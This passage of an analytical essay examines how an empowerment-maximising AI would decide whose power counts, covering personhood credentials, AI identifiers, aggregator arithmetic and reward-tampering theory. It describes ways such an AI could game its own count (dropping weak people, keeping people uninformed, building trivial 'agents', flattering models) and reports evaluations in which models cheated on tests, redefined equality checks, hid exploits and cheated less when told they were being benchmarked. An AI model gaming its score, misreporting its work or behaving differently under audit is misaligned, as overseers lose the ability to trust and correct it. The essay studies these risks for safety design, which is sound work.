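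Either version requires a model of what a group would do if its members shared a goal. This requirement is demanding, but it could also be the main advantage of measuring collective power. A union's ballots, officers and strike fund let its members act on a shared goal in a way that a million strangers with the same goal mostly can't. If the model captures this difference, the AI has a reason to help people organise and to leave their organisations intact. If the model assumes perfect coordination, it will rate an unorganised crowd as being as powerful as a union of the same size, and the AI will have no reason to support unions.

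The number of groups is a more serious obstacle. Three people can form 7 groups, 20 people can form more than a million, and 300 people can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. The designer therefore has to choose which groups to include, which brings back the original problem of who counts. A register of companies and associations would be a convenient list, but it would favour people who sit on several boards and leave out workers whose union the state has banned.

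## Limiting the count to humans

Even if we could show that a union or a company is an agent, we would not know whether an AI should give it more power. The tests only check whether a system predicts, adapts and pursues goals. To reward an AI for empowering everything that passes them, we would also have to assume that being an agent is enough to deserve power.

That assumption fails for a bot that steals from bank accounts and changes its method whenever the banks change their defences. The bot passes the causal test more clearly than most office software, but nobody would want an AI to give it more options. A newborn baby does badly on most of the tests, since it makes no plans and its movements are hard to predict from any goal, yet hardly anyone would conclude that an AI may disregard what the baby will be able to do.

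In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) define agency generously. They describe agents by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents with low levels of these capacities, unlike a grain of sand that drifts along a path similar to the larva's. This seems sensible as an account of agency, but it gives an AI no reason to empower the vacuum cleaner.

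The word "person" has several meanings too. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that lawyers use it for anything the law regards as capable of having rights or duties, including companies, and that moral philosophers may apply it to some animals. The paper uses it only for human beings and takes no position on whether future AI systems could be moral or legal persons. Most designers of AI that empowers people have also counted only humans.

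### A given set of humans

Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given. Of the five systems in the trading company's building, only the office worker belongs to this set. The designer can exclude the script, however many orders it can place, without a theory of agency. The firm is also outside the set, even if it is an agent in its own right.

This rule also protects the worker in a way that the behavioural tests could not. She stays on the list even if the AI learns to predict her every movement, and she doesn't count for less if she is indecisive or ill. One of Heitzig and Potham's conditions requires the total to depend only on how much power people have, regardless of who has it. Ordinary people can also check and dispute a list of humans much more easily than a score for goal-directedness.

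Hostile humans are on the list as well. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves, because the harm could reduce their power later, and even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others, because the formula penalises unequal power. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis. If it is right, the aggregator partly determines which kinds of power a person should get, so the list doesn't have to.

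An obvious objection is that the rule excludes animals by stipulation. A dog adapts when the effects of its actions change, but it is not on the list. A guide dog would get some indirect protection because its owner can do less without it, but many wild animals have no human who relies on them in this way.

Adding animals to the list would be a large change. With Heitzig and Potham's aggregator and ξ = 1, a person with 10 bits of power adds 1/1,024 to the sum that the AI tries to keep low, and a hen with 1 bit adds 1/2. One hen would therefore count as much as 512 such people. A designer who wanted to include hens would need a different aggregator.

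Limiting the count to humans excludes future artificial minds as well as animals. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that states might recognise an AI as a person if it could reason, had autonomy and a lasting identity, and was sentient or conscious. Under the proposal, the AI would also have to meet moral requirements, such as being able to make and keep promises. The paper does not claim that any existing system qualifies, but it allows that some may in the foreseeable future. An AI with a fixed list of humans would not count such a system as an agent, just as it does not count the thermostat.

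The moral requirements concern entitlement more than agency, and the thieving bot would fail them however well it reasoned. A newborn would fail them too, since it can't keep a promise, but no one proposes testing babies. Humans would count automatically, while an AI would have to qualify. People who think the same standard should apply to every mind will find this hard to accept. A designer who mainly wants to avoid giving power to software by mistake may consider it a reasonable precaution, at least if a legislature can amend the list later.

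The AI must also be able to tell who is human. Heitzig and Potham expect this to become an issue in very large settings, along with questions of population ethics. A designer can list the two people who live in a flat, but an AI whose actions affected a whole country would need a rule for foetuses, for patients whose brains have permanently stopped working, and for everyone born after the designer made the list.

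Births also change the score. When ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits of power each have an aggregate power of 1 bit. If a baby with 0 bits joins them, the aggregate falls to −0.58 bits even though neither adult has lost any power. This gives the AI a reason to prefer that fewer people be counted.

### What can happen to someone left out

In practice, the "given set of humans" has often contained one user. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how this affects other people nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives a fuller account of the same test suite.

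Each test takes place on a small grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are programs that each plan a path to their own goal. The assistant doesn't know either goal and learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment. It estimates that empowerment as if the user moved at random. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler objectives: the variance of the user's possible final positions, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of those states.

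In the first grid, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander needs to get out of a narrow hallway. The assistant blocks the hallway with a box and never pulls it back. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had only moved aside. In the second grid, the assistant can push boxes but not pull them. It helps the user less than in the first grid and harms the bystander about as much.

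The assistant in the third grid has no body and can move any box. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do this more often during training, although its objective did not include the bystander. Freezing presumably helps because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids under all four objectives.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goals and the keys that the people had to collect before entering them. With the empowerment objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. The other four all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box to the right.

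The researchers designed the original grids by hand, and each needed a bottleneck that only one figure could pass at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also reports harm to the bystander in 27% to 96% of a wider range of generated grids, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and what it can do. These rates may not hold in homes or offices.

The paper also proves a condition under which the bystander ends up worse off. Let δ be the least that the bystander loses each time the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense. Let η be how many more of these trade-offs the assistant makes than some reference assistant, with later ones counting for less. If ε is the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander is worse off overall whenever

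η × δ > ε

This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that no single large harm is necessary. Ten extra trade-offs that each lose 0.1 bits outweigh any other gain of less than 1 bit.

Adding the bystander to the objective mostly solved the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment in the 106 harmful layouts, it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, meaning they reached their goal more often, but the user earned less than with an assistant that served only the user. This is a drawback for someone who has bought a personal assistant, but it is less of an objection to an AI meant to empower people in general, since such an AI has no reason to favour the user.

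The bystander represents a human, so a list of all humans would have included them. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), a conference abstract on this work, gives an example from caregiving, where a machine that increases one patient's independence also affects carers and family. Animals and any future artificial minds would be in the bystander's position even if every human were listed. The thermostat was fairly safe without being listed because the worker uses it. An animal whose habitat is in the way of a new road would be no better protected than the bystander, who was of no use to the user.

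### Infants, patients and people who act through software

An infant's place on the list doesn't depend on how much the infant can do. Suppose one infant has 0 bits of power and each of 100 adults has 10 bits. With Heitzig and Potham's aggregator and ξ = 1, the infant accounts for 91% of the sum that determines aggregate power. Raising the infant to 1 bit would add 0.88 bits to aggregate power, while doubling the options of all 100 adults would add only 0.07 bits.

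Babies need a great deal of attention, but giving them more options is often the wrong way to help. A gate at the top of the stairs limits what a crawling child can do now, so an AI that looked only an hour ahead might open it. An AI that looked years ahead and predicted accidents well would keep the gate shut, because a bad fall could cost the child far more options later. The infant's protection therefore depends on how far ahead the AI looks, as well as on whether the AI counts the infant as an agent.

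Someone under anaesthetic does nothing for a few hours, so tests based on behaviour can't identify her as an agent, and her channel capacity is zero if the horizon ends before she wakes. A list of humans still includes her. The AI also needs to measure her power over a period that extends past the operation. Otherwise it would see only that she is losing all her options, and might try to stop the surgeon.

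Heitzig and Potham's discounted measure can do this. Suppose that on waking in three hours she could reliably attain any of 1,000 goals. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, each capability is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. Taking ζ = 2 and counting her present state as one more goal that she has already attained, her power during the operation is

I = log₂(1 + 1,000 × 0.97²) ≈ 9.9 bits

which is almost the same as when she is awake. With a discount factor of 0.5 per hour, the figure would drop to about 4.1 bits. A patient who will never wake has 0 bits under either factor. She would still be on the list, but an AI that can't increase her power has no reason to do anything for her, although her family and doctors may think that she is owed care.

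An office worker who acts through a software assistant is clearly human, but it is less clear which actions are hers. If the AI credited her with all of the assistant's influence, it could raise her power score by letting the assistant do more without asking her. If it credited users with none of that influence, a paralysed man who does everything through software would appear to have almost no power, and the AI could take his software away without lowering his score.

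A better method is to measure the channel from what the person does to what happens as a result, with the assistant as a link in the middle. Suppose the worker can give four different instructions and the assistant can carry out 1,024 different tasks. Her instructions can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however capable the assistant is, because information about her choice can't increase as it passes through the assistant. Her score could rise if the assistant understood a fifth instruction, but not if it only started new tasks by itself.

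This method undervalues one kind of delegation. "Book whichever flight is best for me" is a single instruction, so it carries little information, but it may get a user a better flight than any she could have specified. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure would count this benefit.

An AI that sees only the assistant's messages also has to find out whom the assistant is working for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a digital token for this purpose. The service that verifies the user's identity issues a token showing that she has authorised the assistant to carry out certain kinds of task. A token that covers buying office supplies would show that she permitted such purchases, but not that she wanted a particular item or quantity.

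### Accounts that may be people or bots

The list is hardest to apply online. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, bots submitted nearly 18 million. An AI that counted each of those comments as a person would have added that many false entries to its list.

Even a good detector would count many bots as human if bots were common. Suppose a website has 1,000 human users and 99,000 bots, and a detector classifies 99% of each correctly. It would accept 990 people and 990 bots, so half of the accepted accounts would be bots. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could already solve many of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and that AI-run accounts were becoming harder to tell from human ones.

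Personhood credentials are a proposed way to show that an account belongs to a person without judging its behaviour. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check includes some offline evidence, such as a passport that the applicant had to collect in person. The holder can then use a cryptographic proof to show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so neither the websites nor the issuer can follow the person from one site to the next. The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography, as was the case in 2024.

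A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using the account now. People can lend, sell or lose their credentials, and someone can open an account and then let an AI run it. Adler and colleagues would require holders to periodically reconfirm their identity, which limits the problem without removing it. Credentials also don't reveal who somebody is, so a holder can still open an account and pretend to be somebody else.

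The privacy protections also make it harder for an AI to count people. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution has too much control, and each issuer may give a person only one credential. Someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on each of ten websites. The credentials would correctly show that a human had enrolled for all 50 accounts, but the AI couldn't tell that it was the same human. A website that accepts credentials from only one issuer could still count its own users correctly.

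Another approach is to identify the AI systems rather than the humans. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session. The identifier could include test results, past incidents or, in high-stakes settings, the user's identity. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking each action to the AI agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. *AICID* (2026) has a working prototype of an identifier for AI systems that contribute to research. Each record is meant to name a human operator and lets indexing services classify the contributor as non-human.

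An AI could use such links to count the operator once, regardless of the number of assistants. Counting the identifiers themselves would be a mistake because, under Chan and colleagues' definition, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer ten times creates ten new instances. Version labels and fingerprints of a model's weights don't settle the number either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents from the same release can share both, and it relies on cryptographic identifiers to distinguish them.

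Chan and colleagues list several conditions for relying on an identifier. It must arrive unaltered, come from the author it names and belong to the system presenting it, and the recipient must trust that author. An attacker could forge an identifier or attach a genuine one to a different system. Much software will have no identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that extending the scheme to all programs may not be feasible, in which case the trading script would be left out.

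Tracing an AI system to its owner may also lead to something that isn't on the list. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI agent's obligations to a legal person. The registry would exclude agents set up to act on their own behalf, and an agent that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired. These rules would help keep the thieving bot out of anything the registry governs. But a legal person can be a company, so the record may not identify the human whose options the AI should protect.

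| What the account presents | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A personhood credential | A human enrolled with the issuer | Who controls the account now, and how many others the same person has |
| A trustworthy AI identifier | An AI system is involved | Whose choices it carries out, unless the record includes the user |
| A delegation token | A user authorised certain tasks | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
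| Nothing | Very little | Almost everything |

Many accounts without a credential will belong to real people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and they warn that refugees may struggle to get a credential and that hostile governments could withhold them from dissidents. An AI that counted only credential holders would exclude many people who already have little power. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit AI systems without identifiers, perhaps with limits on what they can do. An AI could similarly give unverified accounts ordinary help but refuse them large transfers of money or control. This would limit what a bot could gain by pretending to be human, but a refugee without papers would face the same limit.

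## How an AI could profit from doing the counting

An AI that gives less help to accounts without credentials will sometimes mistake a refugee for a bot. This is an honest mistake if it doesn't raise the AI's score. Honest mistakes also include taking bots for people, and better evidence makes both kinds rarer. But when an AI's score depends on a count of agents and the AI does the counting, some mistakes raise the score. Better evidence won't remove these, and a more capable AI will find more of them.

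*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an incentive in a way that separates the two kinds. An AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. The AI can leave the refugee off its list, so it has an instrumental goal to do so if her absence would raise the score.

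An AI can learn to make a rewarded mistake without planning to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them with a reward model meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, but that reward model happened to give higher scores to text about mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention such creatures, and the habit grew as OpenAI trained new models on their outputs. If training happened to reward a model slightly more for classifying chatbots as agents, its count of agents could drift in the same way.

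### The aggregator decides which mistakes pay

Suppose ten people in the trading company's office have 3 bits of empowerment each, and the AI's score is a plain sum, which comes to 30. If the AI also counts 1,000 thermostats as agents, with 1 bit each, the score rises to 1,030, although nobody in the office has gained anything. To reach 1,030 by helping the ten people, the AI would have to give each of them another 100 bits, which means multiplying each person's options by about 10³⁰.

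With Heitzig and Potham's proposed aggregator, which is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I) when ξ = 1, the AI would profit from the opposite mistake.

| Who is on the list | Sum of 2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with 1 bit each | 1 | 0 |
| The same two and a third person with 1 bit | 1.5 | About −0.58 |
| Only one of the two | 0.5 | 1 |

The figures apply to a design that keeps Heitzig and Potham's formula but lets the AI decide who is counted. Heitzig and Potham do not make this calculation, because their paper fixes the set of humans in advance.

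The effect follows from one of the conditions behind the formula. Heitzig and Potham require that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, because they don't want the most powerful people to affect P much. An all-powerful person therefore contributes zero to the sum, just like someone who isn't on the list. Removing someone from the list raises the score exactly as much as making that person all-powerful, and it is far easier.

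The AI would gain most by leaving the people with the least power out of the count. In the earlier example of an infant with 0 bits and 100 adults with 10 bits each, raising the infant to 1 bit adds 0.88 bits to P, while leaving the infant out adds 3.5. If a designer raised ξ to 2 to protect the weak more strongly, the reward for leaving the infant out would rise to 13.4 bits.

Even routine record-keeping can change an AI's incentives. Suppose one of two people with 1 bit each dies. If the dead person stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls from 0 to −0.58, so the AI has a reason to prevent the death. But P rises to 1 if a clerk removes the dead person from the list, which gives the AI a reason to welcome the death.

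Other aggregators reward other mistakes:

| Aggregator | Admitting another system | Leaving out a member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| P | Lowers the score | Raises it, most of all for the weakest member |
| Minimum | Lowers the score if the newcomer is the weakest | Raises the score if that member alone was the weakest |
| Average | Raises the score if the newcomer is above average | Raises the score if the member was below average |

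With any aggregator that responds to power, some counting mistakes will raise the AI's score, though a designer can choose which ones. If adding a member never changed the score, whatever that member's power, then Ana alone would score the same as Ana and Ben together, and so would Ben alone. Every list would have the same score, and the AI would have no reason to empower anyone.

### Editing the list

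The obvious safeguard is for someone other than the AI to set the rule or list that determines who counts. Heitzig and Potham's design does this, and so does their one learning experiment, reported in the 2025 version of the theory. They placed a robot and a person in a small grid, with the person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way. It never had to decide who counted, because the person was the only one on the list.

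A list for a whole country needs regular updates, and the AI may be able to influence whoever makes them. Everitt and colleagues study this kind of problem in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user to have the mistake corrected, or step on certain tiles to change the reward settings itself. An agent that maximises its reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then pushes them all into the goal area.

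One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge its plans by the rule it has now. An ordinary agent at time k maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at a later time t and Θ_t is the reward rule in force at that time. The revised agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where Θ_k is the present rule. In the office, a plan to strike off one of two people with 1 bit each would score 1 by the list it creates. By the present list it scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so the AI has no reason to carry it out.

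The remedy has a drawback if the agent also considers how a new rule would change its later behaviour. Such an agent protects its present rule, including any mistakes in it. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Likewise, an AI whose list accidentally left out the night cleaner would have a reason to avoid the clerk who was about to add her, because after the change it would spend some of its effort on someone its present list ignores.

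Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent, which plans as if it would follow its present rule forever, even though the rule may change. This agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. It is also less careful about protecting the rule from accidents, so the choice depends on whether a designer worries more about accidental changes or about mistakes nobody can correct.

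The result for the alternative agent requires that the rule not itself affect the world, and that the reward depend on the state of the world and not on what the rule later becomes. A counting rule could easily violate the first assumption. If people know that the AI counts only those who hold a credential, they will rearrange their lives to get one, and the AI may want to change the rule to influence what they do.

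A fixed rule also doesn't stop the AI from changing the things the rule applies to. If the rule is a test of agency, the AI can influence which systems pass it.

### Changing people until they fail

Under P, the AI gains when people fail the test. A person can fail a test based on the intentional stance by becoming so routine that a mechanical rule predicts their behaviour better than a goal does. An AI that manages the office worker's day could schedule the same tasks in the same order, draft her replies and always put her usual choice at the top of the menu. She would still have all her options but would seldom use them. If predictions based on her habits came to give each action she took a probability of 95%, and predictions based on her goals gave it 90%, 100 actions would shift the odds towards "device" by a factor of about 220.

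If the worker's place on the list is guaranteed, the AI's incentive is reversed. Heitzig and Potham point out that people may choose better in some circumstances than in others, and that an AI using their measure would then have a reason to bring about the ones where they choose better. The AI might therefore improve the worker's judgment or weaken it, depending on whether she could be dropped from the count.

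An AI can exploit the causal test in a different way, because the test requires people to adapt to changes that they can learn about. The worker regularly fills in a form that goes to her manager. The AI redirects the form to a mailbox that nobody reads, and doesn't tell her. She keeps filling it in, and the AI records that her behaviour didn't change when the form stopped having any effect. The AI has reduced her influence and produced evidence that she isn't an agent, without saying anything false.

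A stricter rule could require proof, preferably from someone other than the AI, that the person knew about the change. Such proof is hard to get when most of what people read at work passes through the AI, and a delivered message doesn't prove that anyone read or believed it. A fixed list of humans works better because the people on it don't have to pass a test to count as agents.

Even a fixed list leaves the AI some reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham say their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make everyone's goals harder to attain. For example, two departments might each overspend a shared budget if they knew the other was about to do so, and the AI could let each believe the other would hold back. They suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts. This would encourage the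 AI to share its predictions, but a designer would have to decide how many bits to subtract for a gap of a given size.

### Building systems that pass

If the AI's objective is a plain sum over every system that counts as an agent, the AI can raise the total by building more such systems. A programmer could write one in a few lines: a program that controls a two-way switch, keeps a tally of which position gives better results, and uses that position. If the results are reversed, the tally eventually changes and the program switches, so it counts as an agent because it adapts for the sake of its effects. Each copy with its own switch adds 1 bit, so ten copies add as much to the total as doubling the options of all ten people in the office.

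Weighting each system by the evidence for its agency doesn't help, because programs are so much easier to test than people.

In online discussions of an AI that would maximise everyone's agency, some people worry that it might pursue an imitation of agency instead. This could happen in two ways. The AI might fill its computers with simple programs that meet the definition of an agent, in which case the score would be accurate but the definition too weak. Or it might feed its scoring program false information, so that the program counts agents that don't exist.

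Everitt and colleagues call the second kind of failure "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function). The reward function stays the same, but the agent corrupts its input. They conclude that, if their assumptions hold, suitable design principles can remove the agent's incentive to do this or to change the reward function. Their analysis deliberately excludes the first kind of failure, in which an agent exploits a reward function without interfering with it, so it doesn't protect against a computer full of switches.

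### No credit for the AI's own changes

A designer could give the AI no reward for any change it makes to the list. Everitt and colleagues describe a related method for reward functions that an agent learns from a user. The agent works out which reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that one. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the mistake, so it gathers diamonds.

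The same idea extends naturally to counting. Let C₀ be the set of systems that would have counted if the AI had followed the harmless policy. The score is then

Score = F(actual empowerment of the members of C₀)

The 1,000 switch programs add nothing to the count, because they would not have existed without the AI. The worker whose days the AI has made routine still counts, because she would have passed the test if the AI had not interfered. The AI still gets full credit for giving her more options. If the rule gave no credit for people the AI had altered, it would also remove the reward for teaching someone to read.

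The method works less well over time. A child whose parents met through a service the AI provided would not have been born under the harmless policy, so the child is not in C₀. Who is born depends on many small accidents, and after a century C₀ might include hardly anyone alive. The designer could make an exception and count every human, however they came to exist, but under P the AI would then gain by preventing births, since each new person lowers the score.

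The AI usually also has to work out who would have counted. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents of this kind may seek more information than people wish to give, and they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In the office, an AI trying to establish who belonged in C₀ might run the intrusive experiments that the causal test requires, though it would have no reason to falsify the results.

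### Choosing a convenient boundary

An AI can also change the count of agents without changing anything in the world. Ten people with 3 bits each have a P of −0.32. If their choices are independent, the AI can describe all ten as a single agent with 30 bits, which raises P to 30. If P were a plain sum of bits, merging people would not raise it, but the AI could raise it by splitting instead, for example by counting every clerk in a chain who passes on the same order as a separate agent.

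One defence is to calculate the score under several definitions and use the worst result. With the ten people counted separately, P is −0.32 whatever the merged figure is, so the AI can't improve the worst result by redrawing the boundary. The same method stops the AI from gaining by counting thermostats under a plain sum. A definition that includes them gives 1,030, but one that includes only people still gives 30.

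The drawback of taking the worst result is that one definition controls the objective. Under a plain sum, the narrowest definition always gives the lowest total. If that definition counts only people with credentials, the AI gets no reward for helping anyone else. P is instead lowest under the broadest definition. Adding 1,000 thermostats with 1 bit each to the ten people lowers P from −0.32 to about −9, so the AI would concentrate on the thermostats. It could raise their power or, if the list is not fixed, scrap them.

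The definitions also have to fail in different ways. A switch program has a channel of influence, pursues an obvious goal and adapts when the payoffs change, so it could pass three of the tests. If it did, only a list of humans would exclude it.

### Flattering models of the world

The AI estimates what people can do using its own model of the world, so an inaccurate model could also raise its score. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and sets of goals, and so lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

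The possible gains are large. In the earlier example of a person who often picks wrongly among 100 options, assuming she never makes mistakes would raise her calculated power from 1.5 bits to 6.6. The AI would then have a reason to overwhelm her with choices, because its calculation would count them as help.

The model's level of detail matters too. If the worker can set the office to any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, a model that records whole degrees gives her 11 attainable goals, or 3.5 bits. A model that records tenths gives her 101 goals, or 6.7 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the measure, and they offer a version in which the goals follow automatically from the model's states. This prevents the AI from inventing goals separately, but the number of goals still depends on how finely the model divides the world.

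A designer could remove the most direct pressure towards flattery by training the model only to predict accurately, with no reward for high scores. But the AI's actions affect which predictions turn out to be right. A model that expects the worker to accept the first suggestion will look accurate if the AI makes every other suggestion hard to find. Heitzig and Potham say that such self-influencing predictions are unavoidable and suggest handling them by asking the model counterfactual questions.

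Their other precaution is not to maximise fully. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(β × Q)

where Q is the long-term score that it expects from the action, in bits, and β sets how strongly it prefers high scores. Heitzig and Potham recommend a finite β because some actions will only seem to empower people, whether through errors in the model or because the measure misses something important.

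In the 2025 experiment, β reached 5. At that value, the AI is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to take an action it expects to yield 1 extra bit as an alternative without that gain. If it expects one dishonest way of counting to yield 1 bit more than each of 100 equally good honest actions, it takes the dishonest one about 24% of the time. Over ten such choices, the chance that it counts dishonestly at least once is about 94%. If a counting mistake is worth 1,000 bits, a β of 5 does almost nothing to restrain the AI from exploiting it. A much smaller β would help, but it would also make the AI less likely to take actions that really empower people.

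Heitzig and Potham mention using aggregate power as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would help its user with whatever they wanted, provided that human power in general didn't fall. This removes the reward for pushing the count ever higher, but a false count can still let the AI do harm. Two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0. If the AI stops counting one of them, P rises to 1, and the AI can then reduce the other person to 0 bits, which brings P back to 0. The AI has stayed within its limit, although one person has lost all their power and the other is no longer counted.

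### How models treat other scoring rules

In the experiments on empowering others, the designers chose whose power counted, so the results could not show an AI manipulating the list of whose power counts. The evidence that an AI might do this comes from AI models that have exploited other scoring rules.

In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

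METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR classified the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
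| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. But if the model had decided which attempts counted, it could have raised its score more than twentyfold without properly completing any more tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example closer to the facsimile. OpenAI's o3 had to write a program whose output a scorer would compare with the correct answer. The model redefined the "equals" operation so that the scorer's comparison always came out true, even though the program had not done the calculation.

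METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, and METR suggests this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder. An AI that keeps its own count of agents would know a good deal about how the count affects its score.

o3 also seemed to understand what users wanted. METR asked the model ten times whether one of its cheating plans respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

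None of these cases involved a list of agents, so the evidence for the individual routes is still indirect:

| Route | Aggregator that rewards it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the list | Plain sum for additions, P for removals | Argued; models have tampered with other scoring code |
| Making people routine | P | Argued |
| Keeping people uninformed | P | Argued |
| Building simple systems that pass | Plain sum | Argued |
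| Feeding false information to the scorer | Either | Argued for agent counts; observed on a programming task |
| Choosing a convenient boundary | Either | Argued |
| Learning a flattering model | Either | Argued; Heitzig and Potham name the risk |

### Human audit

People could check the AI's count, and a list of agents is easier to check than a program. If 1% of a million entries are false, an auditor who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Such an audit would quickly expose an AI that had filled its list with thermostats.

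It is harder to tell whether a less obvious entry belongs there. METR reports that recognising a cheat can take careful reading and familiarity with the task, and it expects this to get harder as models improve. In one comparison, METR searched the same runs for cheating by looking at unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, while reading the transcripts turned up two more and checking the scores turned up one more.

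If auditors punish the AI for each false entry they find, they discourage false entries but also reward the AI for making ones they can't detect. METR recommends correcting the flaw in the scoring function instead. For the office, this would mean changing the rule that counted the thermostats as agents, which is possible only if the AI doesn't protect the current rule.

Testing the AI before giving it the job may not reveal how it will behave later. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. An AI that counted honestly only during an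 audit would show the same pattern as Fable 5.2, though these results are tentative and come from a few days' work on a single environment.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In most of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs, but in some of the remaining cases it misreported the numbers that its solution used. METR had written that GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less open misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

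The auditors also need independence. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Under P, the AI gains by leaving people out, and omissions are the hardest errors to find. An auditor can't find them by sampling the AI's list, however large the sample, because the missing people aren't on it. The auditor needs a second list, such as a census, compiled by people who gain nothing by leaving anyone out. But refugees and others without papers are often missing from official records too, so the two lists could agree while both leave them out.
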